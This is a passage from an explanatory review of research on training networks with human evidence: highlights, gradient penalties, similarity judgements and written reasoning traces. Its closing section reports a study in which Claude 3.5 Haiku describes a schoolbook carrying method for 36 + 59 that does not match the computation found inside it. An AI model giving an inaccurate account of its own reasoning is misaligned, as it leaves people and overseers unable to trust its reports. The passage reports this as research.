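The loss rises as the attention weight on a marked word approaches 0 or the weight on an unmarked word approaches 1. If a person marks only "dreadful" in the review "Friday's film was dreadful", weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on the four words give a loss of 0.68, while weights of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.11. Attention weights add up to 1, so if the person marks five words, the loss is lowest when each gets 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network to weight all the marked words equally, even if one of them is enough to decide the answer.

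Kamp and colleagues tried this with four small transformers of 110 to 160 million weights. Their 14 tasks, drawn from six datasets, ranged from judging film reviews to detecting whether a sentence contains a person's name. They trained each model three times per task with the marks and three times without. On average, the marks helped BERT on 6 tasks, Pythia on 7, ModernBERT on 8 and GPT-Neo on 6, so they were about as likely to help as not. Going by the reported percentages, the gains were consistent across the three runs in only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, 5 of them with BERT.

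BERT gained most in a task where the test data differed from the training data. The model had to decide whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Models tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of how people argue, so they do worse when the topic changes. Training on the evidence people marked raised BERT's score by 1% when the training and test sentences covered the same topics, and by 14% when the topics were new. Pythia and GPT-Neo gained nothing in either test.

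Marks might not raise a model's score because the model already relies on the marked words, or because the marks steer it away from a shortcut that works on the test set. In the second case, a lower score could be a good sign, but only a test without the shortcut would show the benefit.

Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency was a poor predictor of which highlights made the best training material, though they had expected the most sufficient ones to work best. Across datasets, only BERT showed even a moderate correlation in the expected direction, and it could easily have been due to chance. Among individual examples, models tended to do better where the highlight was less sufficient. This is partly because the researchers calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct label. If a model gives that label a high probability on the full text, the probability can drop further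 when the model sees only the highlight.

### Penalising evidence that should not count

Attention regularisation rewards the network for using marked words. Ross and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2017 and penalised it for using evidence that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

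The first term is the penalty for wrong answers. In it, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked part $d$ of the example as irrelevant. The derivative is the input gradient of the log probabilities, and squaring it penalises both positive and negative gradients. The last term is a common way to keep the network's weights, $\theta$, small. An example without marks has $A_{nd} = 0$ everywhere, so it adds nothing to the middle term, and people can annotate as few examples as they like.

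Researchers usually try several values of a setting like $\lambda_1$ and keep the one that does best on held-out data. That fails here because a network that uses the shortcut will do better on held-out data containing the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead raised $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms were about the same size, which in most experiments meant a value of 1,000.

They tested the method on coloured pictures, five pixels by five, that either of two rules could classify. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Both rules fit the labels equally well, but the networks always learned the one about corners. When penalised for using the corners, they learned the other rule. Fifty annotated pictures, 0.2% of the data, were enough to make them switch, as long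 as every training batch included some of them. A network penalised for using anything except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, whereas one trained only on the labels needed almost 10,000.

A harder test used handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a small grey patch in one corner of each image. In the training images, the patch's shade matched the digit: on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the patch was 255 for a 0 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When training penalized the network for relying on the patches, it did as well as the same network trained on digits without patches, which scored 96%. This is better evidence than a comparison of importance scores, because the researchers changed the patches and the network remained accurate.

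However, Ross and colleagues knew what to penalise because they had created the shortcut themselves. When the shortcut is unknown, they suggest training a series of networks, penalising each new one for relying on what earlier ones relied on most, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits, the second network was already as accurate as one trained without patches, although some later networks used the patches again.

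### Marks that help and marks that do not

Most annotators mark what is relevant, and Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found in *What to Learn, and How* that training a network to match these marks as exactly as possible is not the best way to improve its accuracy. In their two-part network, the first part learns from human marks which words to select, and the second answers from those words alone. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model, this two-part network, and the best of several adjusted versions of it. For the last two, it also gives the F1 between the selected words and the human marks.

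| Task | BERT, no marks | Two-part network | Best adjusted version | F1 with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers about a passage | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 0.47, then 0.57 |
| Fact-checking | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 0.68, then 0.81 |
| Comparing two sentences | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 0.59, then 0.60 |

On the first task, the marks contained useful information. The accuracy of ordinary BERT rose from 68% to 74% when it was given only what people had marked. Training the two-part network on the marks raised the F1 from 0.22 to 0.47 but left accuracy at 67%.

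To find out why, Carton and colleagues altered the human marks and gave BERT the resulting text. The advantage over the full text disappeared once they had removed about 40% of the marked words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Missing evidence therefore harms a network's performance more than selecting too much, though F1 weights the two errors equally.

The best version for the first task counts an error on a marked word five times as heavily as one on an unmarked word. It selects whole sentences, and its second part receives the full text with each word tagged as important or unimportant. These changes raised the share of marked words that the network found from 53% to 78%. But as Carton and colleagues acknowledge, a network that receives the unimportant words may use them. The selected words in the most accurate version are therefore also the weakest evidence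 of how the network reached its answer. The gain on sentence pairs was not statistically significant.

Kamp and colleagues' work on hate speech also supports generous marking. Several people had annotated each post, and training on every word that anyone had marked mostly helped more than training only on the words that everyone had marked.

Some highlights are misleading. In the task about passages, BERT answered 26% of the examples wrong when it saw only the highlight, and it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly from the full text. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring such highlights in training, but this made no difference on this task and lowered accuracy on the other two, perhaps because the model had less to learn from.

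Gains have remained small in more recent work. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained RoBERTa to classify 20,148 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. They added a second output that predicts which words people marked, hoping that the layers it shares with the classifier would learn to use those words too. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.6%. However, the paper also reports an accuracy of 69.2% for RoBERTa without the marks, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that they helped.

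Talukdar and colleagues calculated importance scores with two standard methods that had not been used in the loss. After training, the scores from both methods agreed slightly better with the human marks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.58 for one method and from 0.47 to 0.50 for the other. The researchers' main concern was that explanations are more plausible for posts about some groups of people than for posts about others. Training on marks alone narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.052. Adding a loss term that discourages the network from encoding the group reduced the gap to 0.030.

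### The neural harmonizer

The case for training on marks looks stronger for photographs, because the most accurate networks agree with people less than some older ones do. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, DenseNet121 matched people best, and agreement got worse among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, agreed with people no more than a network with 63% accuracy did. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

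Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the trade-off. The best networks may have found good strategies that people do not use, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used for the comparison. If shortcuts are the cause, training on human marks should be able to improve agreement without reducing accuracy.

Their method, the neural harmonizer, uses the marks from the online game behind their comparison. The game, called ClickMe, covered 196,499 photographs, and the partner for whom players marked them was in fact a neural network. Training compares the human importance map for each photograph with the network's map as follows:

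1. Calculate the input gradient for every pixel, which gives the network's own importance map.
2. Make a series of smaller, blurrier copies of both maps. If the network relies on a spot right next to the one people chose, the full-size maps disagree but the blurry ones nearly match.
3. Rescale every map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Set everything below average to zero, so that only the most important regions count.
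5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each size, and add up the results.

With $g$ for the network's map, $\phi$ for the human map, $P_i$ for the copy at size $i$, $z$ for the rescaling and a plus sign for the removal of negative values, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+}\big\rVert_2 \;+\; L_{\text{answers}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

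Ross and colleagues avoided training the gradients on relevant evidence partly because they could not say how large those gradients should be. The rescaling solves this problem because the harmonizer then compares only relative sizes. Suppose people click on four regions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Gradients of 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001 count as a perfect match because the proportions are the same.

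Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on all of ImageNet, using only the answer loss for photographs without a human map. ViT, a transformer for images, improved the most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar gains on both measures. EfficientNetB0 agreed with people much more than before but was hardly more accurate.

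The harmonised networks, ViT in particular, also behaved more like people in the test where only some of the important pixels are visible, although the loss had no term for this. An ordinary ViT needed to see more of those pixels than people did. This is good evidence that harmonised networks use the regions people mark. It is weaker evidence that they combine those regions as people do, because a network that relies on the marked regions will do well when only those regions are visible, however it combines them.

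The ClickMe maps are still used as a test. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the ClickMe comparison to classifiers built on a pretrained image-generating network. The importance scores for these classifiers had to be calculated differently so that the underlying network would not dominate the scores.

### When the map looks human and the network does not

A highlight does not record how the person combined the evidence, so a network can match it perfectly and still reason badly. In the two sentences about a child who is blond in one and has brown hair in the other, the annotator marked "blond" and "brown", but the marks don't show that both words must describe the same child. A network could rely on exactly those words and still have learned only that two different hair colours mean a contradiction. It would then wrongly predict a contradiction when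 a blond child's mother has brown hair.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a similar fault in importance maps, which show where a network's evidence is but not what the network detects there. Users given such maps could spot biases in simple cases, but the maps did little to help them understand the network in complex ones.

Training can also make an attention map misleading. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) applied attention regularisation to a classifier of film reviews. Its attention weights then resembled the human marks much more closely, but importance scores from other methods hardly changed, which suggests that the predictions still depended on much the same features. When the researchers required scores that take every layer into account to match the marks closely, the network relied more on the marked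 words, but its accuracy fell.

The ordinary version of the training still slightly improved average accuracy on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not seem to come from greater reliance on the marked words. This casts doubt on the idea that BERT succeeded with new argument topics because it learned from the marks what an argument looks like. To support that claim, a researcher should measure importance with a method the loss did not use, or change the suspect evidence and see whether the answer changes, as Ross and colleagues did with their patches.

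The harmonizer's results hold up fairly well. The rise from 28.7% to 72.6% is less impressive than it looks, because Fel and colleagues measured it with the same kind of map they had trained. But an input gradient depends on every layer of the network, and the test with partly visible photographs did not use importance maps from the networks. Greater reliance on human evidence went with higher accuracy for photographs but lower accuracy for reviews, and it is unclear why. Perhaps the background of a photograph is more often a shortcut, while the words that people leave unmarked in a review are often real evidence.

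### Training on judgements of similarity

One way to avoid the problems of importance maps is to train networks on people's judgements of which things are alike. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) does this with a method called AligNet. The human data come from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. According to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most vision networks choose the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

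A vision network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. The similarity of two pictures is the product of their matching numbers, added up. For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$ with similarities $s_{ij}$, $s_{ik}$ and $s_{jk}$, the probability that the network treats $i$ and $j$ as the closest pair, and so $k$ as the odd one out, is (apart from a scaling factor)

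$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Millions of human judgements exist, but they cover only a few thousand pictures, and large networks trained directly on so few pictures soon memorise them and lose other skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the judgements to make a teacher model. They kept the weights of a strong vision network fixed and learned a single linear transformation of its output that made its odd-one-out choices match people's. They trained the transformation on estimated probabilities for each answer, rather than on single choices, so that the model would also learn when people are unsure.

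The teacher then judged millions of new triplets of ImageNet photographs. Other networks, the students, learned to reproduce its probabilities, with an extra penalty for moving far from their original weights. For each triplet the loss is

$$L = \sum p \log\frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair, $q$ is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose a student has similarities of 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for cat and starfish. It then gives these pairs probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and will usually pick the cat as the odd one out. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the loss is 0.84, and training will move the fox and the cat closer together.

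On held-out human judgements, the teacher chose the same picture as people 61.7% of the time, close to the ceiling of 66.7%. To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. The students' agreement with the majority rose most on triplets from broadly different categories, from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people, who are less consistent than a majority, agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The students also became less certain about the triplets that took people longer. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

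AligNet's student networks also became more accurate on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out, so accuracy and agreement with people improved together, as they had with the harmonizer. When the students learned new categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong.

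AligNet changes the network's internal representations directly, so it cannot succeed by altering only an importance map. It moves representations of animal pictures closer together and further from those of plants, even when a lizard and a leaf share a colour and texture. But it trains on answers, most of which come from a teacher model that may mispredict human judgements. The answers also don't show whether a person who picked the starfish as the odd one out was thinking of fur, legs or the sea. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that the method ignores context, that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that some human judgements are not worth copying.

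## Training on written explanations and reasoning traces

Someone who picks the starfish as the odd one out can also write down a reason, for instance that foxes and cats have fur. A written reason can show how pieces of evidence fit together, which a highlight cannot. But a model can learn to write such reasons without changing how it reaches its answers, so much of the research tests what the explanations contribute by moving them, scrambling them or changing who wrote them.

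### Early systems

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues built a system that gave human-sounding reasons for a program's moves in the game *Frogger*. It gave each reason after the program had moved, so the reasons could not affect the play. Twelve players had supplied 225 remarks matched to moves. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar remarks for any situation in the game, and trained a neural network on the grammar's sentences. In new situations, the network produced the right kind of remark 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common kind. People also found its remarks more satisfying than a statement of the move alone or a readout of numbers.

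*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Annotators marked the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words and some others to link them together. If a man is holding a stick in one sentence and walks off empty-handed in the other, the explanation should mention that holding a stick takes a hand. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, about 10% were still wrong or incomplete.

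Explanations were much harder than labels to produce by a shortcut. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in the second sentence of contradictory pairs, so a network can often guess the label without reading the first sentence. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the second sentence alone, the networks got 66 labels right on 100 test pairs, but only about 7 explanations.

### Before or after the answer

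Suppose $x$ is a question and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the words of an explanation and an answer, in whichever order the researcher has put them. The next-word loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The model predicts each word from the question and all the words before it, so it can use an explanation to predict the answer only if the explanation comes first. If the answer comes first, the explanations can improve the model's answers only by changing its weights during training.

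In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) survey ways to train a model to give both an answer and an explanation. Most developers put the explanation first because it lets the model break a hard problem into easier steps, although an early mistake can make the answer wrong. If the answer comes first, mistakes in the explanation don't carry over to it, and the model can stop as soon as it has answered. A third method trains the two as separate tasks, and each example starts with an instruction saying which one to write. This also gives fast answers, but the explanations are more likely to contradict them. Researchers have tried the last two methods only on models with fewer than 3 billion weights, but they have trained models with over 100 billion to explain first.

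The loss also depends heavily on length. A 30-word explanation contributes 30 terms to the sum and a one-word answer contributes one, so training may do little to improve the answer. Camburu and colleagues avoided this by computing the answer and explanation losses separately and giving the answer loss 60% of the weight.

Their first network chose a label and then explained it. It labelled 83.96% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same design without explanations, so learning to explain barely changed its accuracy. Among the pairs it labelled correctly, only 35% of its explanations were correct. They then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but 64% of the explanations were correct. Some of that gain came from adding attention to the network that wrote the explanations;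 without attention, 50% were correct.

In this second design, the label has to depend on the explanation, because the explanation is the only input to the network that chooses the label. That network may still rely on the explanation's phrasing, since "does not imply" usually signals that the question is open. A language model that writes its reasons and then its answer also has the question as input, so its answer may already be determined before it writes the reasons. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on questions with four options, a medical model trained on reasoning traces gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64 before writing any reasoning. Before that training, the figure was 0.75.

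Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested the order directly in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The larger model explained the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from three commonsense datasets, and three small models were trained on its output. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of small model and dataset.

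| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 72.0% |

Explanations helped most when they came after the answer, where the model could not use them to produce it, and shuffling their words there made little difference. The small models cannot have gained this accuracy by learning to follow the argument, because a scrambled explanation contains no argument. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that a few key words connecting the question to the answer account for most of the gain. On one dataset, they put only such words after the answer. Average accuracy was 77.7% with words picked by a gradient method and 73.4% with words picked by people, compared with 76.9% for full explanations and 69.8% for answers alone.

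These were small models answering questions that often need only the right association, such as whether a bodybuilder or a nerd would throw a baseball faster. In a long calculation, by contrast, the model needs each intermediate result to get the next.

### When explanations help

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared training with and without explanations on 18 tasks. (A different Zhu and colleagues trained a model to explain choices between gambles.) They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 20,000 examples of each task. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, which came before the answers, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

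Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of maths problems, and by some amount on two sets of science exam questions. But it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing and sorting news by topic.

The explanations had a better effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers had each model answer every question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all levels of confidence. For example, if a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.9, the gap at that level is 0.3. Training with explanations gave a lower error than training on answers alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where it helped most, the average error was 0.06 with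 explanations and 0.51 without. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on answers alone can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, and that explanations leave less room for this because they give the model more text to learn.

Changes in accuracy and calibration were closely correlated across tasks (0.97), and Zhu and colleagues attribute both to task difficulty. One of their measures of difficulty was the accuracy of a model trained only on answers. By their fitted line, explanations lower accuracy once that figure passes about 84%. (Their printed formula has a plus sign where the argument requires a minus.) This measure makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because a model with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points but can lose many more. Their other measure, the length of the explanations that Llama 2 wrote before fine-tuning,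 does not have this flaw and showed a similar trend. The length of GPT-3.5's explanations showed no clear trend.

The content of the explanations caused the harm. When the researchers replaced the explanations with meaningless filler of the same length on three tasks, accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on answers alone. They also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong only after training with explanations. In 57 cases its reasoning was illogical, in 23 it only restated the question, and in 18 it was sensible but missed the point. For example, the model classified a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business instead of technology because it reasoned that the story concerned a company's decisions. A person might recognise a technology story at once but struggle to say how, so a written explanation for this kind of task may describe unnecessary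 steps.

### Traces written by people and by models

GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations in that study because human ones are expensive. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that training on machine-written solutions worked better than training on careful human ones, even when every machine-written solution ended in a wrong answer.

The researchers used three sets of problems with human solutions: competition maths, school maths and short programming tasks. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-weight model, generated 64 solutions to each problem, and software sorted them by whether the final answer was right. The researchers then trained smaller models on human solutions, machine solutions with right answers, or machine solutions with wrong answers. For some tests, they also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions. The table shows the highest test accuracy each model reached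 during training.

| Task and model | Human | Machine, wrong answer | Machine, right answer | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| Competition maths, Gemma 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| School maths, Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% | – |
| School maths, Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% | – |
| Programming, Gemma 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| Programming, Llama 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% | 45% |
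| Programming, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

The wrong solutions led by only 10 of the 500 test problems on competition maths, but by 11 and 20 points on school maths. Training on the human solutions had little effect. With four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma 2B already scored 17% on competition maths, the same as after training on the human solutions. Qwen 1.5B was an exception on both kinds of maths, where it started at 53% and 69% and gained little from any further training.

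Part of the reason is that a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain correct reasoning. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults, such as a slip in arithmetic, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One problem asked how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two maths courses. Gemma found three ways that include both maths courses. It then counted three more for "algebra and another maths course" and three for "geometry and another maths course", though both phrases describe cases it had already counted. The total of nine is still correct, because there happen to be three ways to take algebra without geometry and three to take geometry without algebra.

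That explains why training on the wrong solutions helped, but not why it helped more than training on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues propose that human text is too different from what the smaller model would write. At the start of training, Gemma 2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, against 0.57 and 0.58 on the two kinds of machine solution. Much of what the model learns from human solutions may therefore be their wording.

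They tested this with the paraphrases, telling the larger model to keep each solution correct and add no new detail. Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, and Gemma 9B did better with the paraphrased human solutions than with any others. So the reasoning in the human solutions was useful once the wording had changed. But the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar to the model being trained. Its perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87, where a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A change that small may not explain a gain of 7 points, and the larger model may also have made the steps clearer, despite its instructions.

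Familiar wording is not enough on its own. The researchers had Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its solutions that had right answers. Gemma 2B's accuracy on competition maths fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter of the training data was flawed, 14% when half was and 8% when all of it was, although the starting loss stayed about the same. Correct answers also mattered in a fourth task, which had no human solutions and asked models to combine given numbers to reach a target, much as in the Game of 24. Training on machine solutions with right answers gave 34% to 38% accuracy, while training on those with wrong answers gave 16% to 21%.

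### Trace length and human response times

People take longer on harder problems, and reasoning models write longer traces for them. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of a model's trace predicts how long people take, both on individual problems and on whole kinds of task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 within seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract puzzles. The models learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, not from data on human response times.

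Researchers disagreed in 2026 about what the match between trace length and human times means. Vankov and others argued that long traces may not reflect real computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length follows established measures of difficulty. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two models at three settings for reasoning effort and found that the match with human times stayed almost the same. They infer that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems. Their finding does not settle the dispute, because padding that grew in proportion to difficulty would match human times just as well.

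Longer questions take people longer to read and give a model more to write about, which could make human response times and trace lengths rise together. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. After the researchers removed the effect of length statistically, trace length was still clearly related to human response time for one of their models, GPT-OSS-120B.

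As with Centaur, a match with human response times does not show what steps the model takes. The McGovern Institute, where the original study was done, reports that the researchers often saw errors or nonsense in traces that led to correct answers. The researchers think the model's actual computation probably does not happen in language.

### Copying a model that reasons

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found that six models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 did not pick up its habit, learned by reinforcement, of spending effort much as people do. (The first phrase in the title comes from a Chinese story about a man who tries to copy another city's way of walking and forgets his own.) The six models had 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Hu and colleagues compared them with ordinary instruction-following versions of the models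 they came from, using de Varda and colleagues' human response times for six tasks.

| | Correlation of length with human time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Students' original models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students gave more correct answers than the original models, but the length of their traces was a worse guide to what people find hard. They also failed to copy the teacher's pattern of trace lengths. Within tasks, the correlation between their trace lengths and the teacher's was 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the original models, although that difference could be due to chance.

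Hu and colleagues attribute the change to what they call linear inflation, in which a student multiplies the length of its reasoning by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is. They base this on the number of tokens each model used per correct answer, calculated by dividing its average reasoning length by its accuracy. The students' figure was about 2.44 times that of the original models. By their account, a student would write 244 tokens where the original model would write 100, and 1,220 where it would write 500.

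Lengthening every trace by the same factor cannot explain why the correlation fell. Hu and colleagues correlated the logarithms of length and time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, leaving the correlation unchanged. The factor of 2.44 is only an average, and the students must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a way that did not follow human difficulty.

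Their explanation of the cause is more convincing. Reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it tends to lead to a correct answer. Fine-tuning on copied traces weights every word equally, so the student gets as much credit for reproducing a filler phrase as for reproducing the step that solves the problem. It learns what long reasoning looks like but gets no signal about when to stop. Still, the experiment had only one teacher trained with reinforcement learning, and that training probably didn't produce most of the teacher's match with people, since DeepSeek-V3, which Hu and colleagues treat as a standard model, reached 0.56.

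The teacher was also a machine, so the result applies to human traces only by analogy. Training on human traces would use the same loss, which weights all words equally. It might distort how the model divides its effort even more, because people who think aloud tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, and a model trained on the transcripts could learn to write least at those points.

### Imitating students and researchers

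Two studies from 2026 compare models' reasoning with that of particular people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) uses 630 remarks by 10 students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. They did not fine-tune the model, so the study tests what it can do with its general training.

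GPT-4.1 wrote much more than the students did, and its text followed far more smoothly from the previous remark. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a complete solution to the problem. Giving the model more information about the problem and the student's work slightly raised the similarity between its text and the student's next remark, from 0.16 to 0.19, where 1 would mean the same content. It also made the text longer and even smoother. There is no measure of how similar two students' next remarks would be to compare these scores with, and two students would probably not say the same thing either.

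GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often the students would succeed. They got about 36% of steps right, but the model put their average chance of success at 69%, and at 83% when it had the extra information. Its predictions were closer when it was asked for a yes or no: it predicted success on 42% of steps without the extra information and 56% with it. Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions that leave out hesitation and mistakes. They expect that imitating novices realistically would require fine-tuning on real transcripts.

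In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to capture how individual scientists think. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They gave a model a researcher's earlier work and asked it to reason as that researcher would about a problem from the researcher's latest topic. The change of topic was meant to stop the model from succeeding by reusing the researcher's favourite methods.

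Three doctoral students rated the results for 100 of the researchers. When GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B had only a researcher's earlier work, the raters classed 89% of each model's outputs as imitation of behaviour. This category included outputs that merely copied old methods and those that tried but failed to reproduce the researcher's way of thinking. They judged that GPT-5.1 had succeeded in 2% of cases and Qwen in none. When the models also had the researcher's other papers on the new topic, the raters classed 93% and 95% of outputs as imitation and 4% and 1% as successes, respectively. The raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their standard was also hard to apply, since authors polish their introductions with help from colleagues and reviewers.

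Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on the earlier papers. Training a single version of Qwen3-8B on all the researchers' papers raised its word overlap with the real introductions from 22% to 27%, but lowered its score for following the researcher's typical line of reasoning from 3.45 to 2.59 out of 5. Training a separate version for each researcher hardly changed that score, and a prompt based on theories of cognition raised it to 3.97 without any training.

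Another language model, GPT-5-nano, assigned these scores, which seem to reflect more than likeness to the researcher. GPT-5.1 scored 4.12 for line of reasoning with no information about the person, while a small Llama model with access to the researcher's actual reasoning scored 3.55. Some of the fall after training may therefore reflect plainer writing, although the rise in word overlap still did not improve the score.

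## Whether the written explanation describes the computation

A model that has learned to write human explanations can also write them about its own answers, where they may be false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and got the right answer, 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, the model described the method that schools teach:

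1. Add the ones. 6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens and the carried 1. 3 + 5 + 1 is 9.
3. Put the digits together to get 95.

The researchers also traced what happened inside the model as it produced the answer. They found two calculations running in parallel:

- A rough calculation treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and gave a total near 92.
- A precise calculation found only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

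The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's explanation was roughly right about the ones digit but wrong about the tens digit, because the researchers found no step that carried a 1.

They identified these calculations from features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. They also showed that the feature for 6 and 9 affects what the model writes. It is active in some academic citations, where the model has to predict a year. For example, volume 36 of one journal came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so another calculation may have contributed to the sum.

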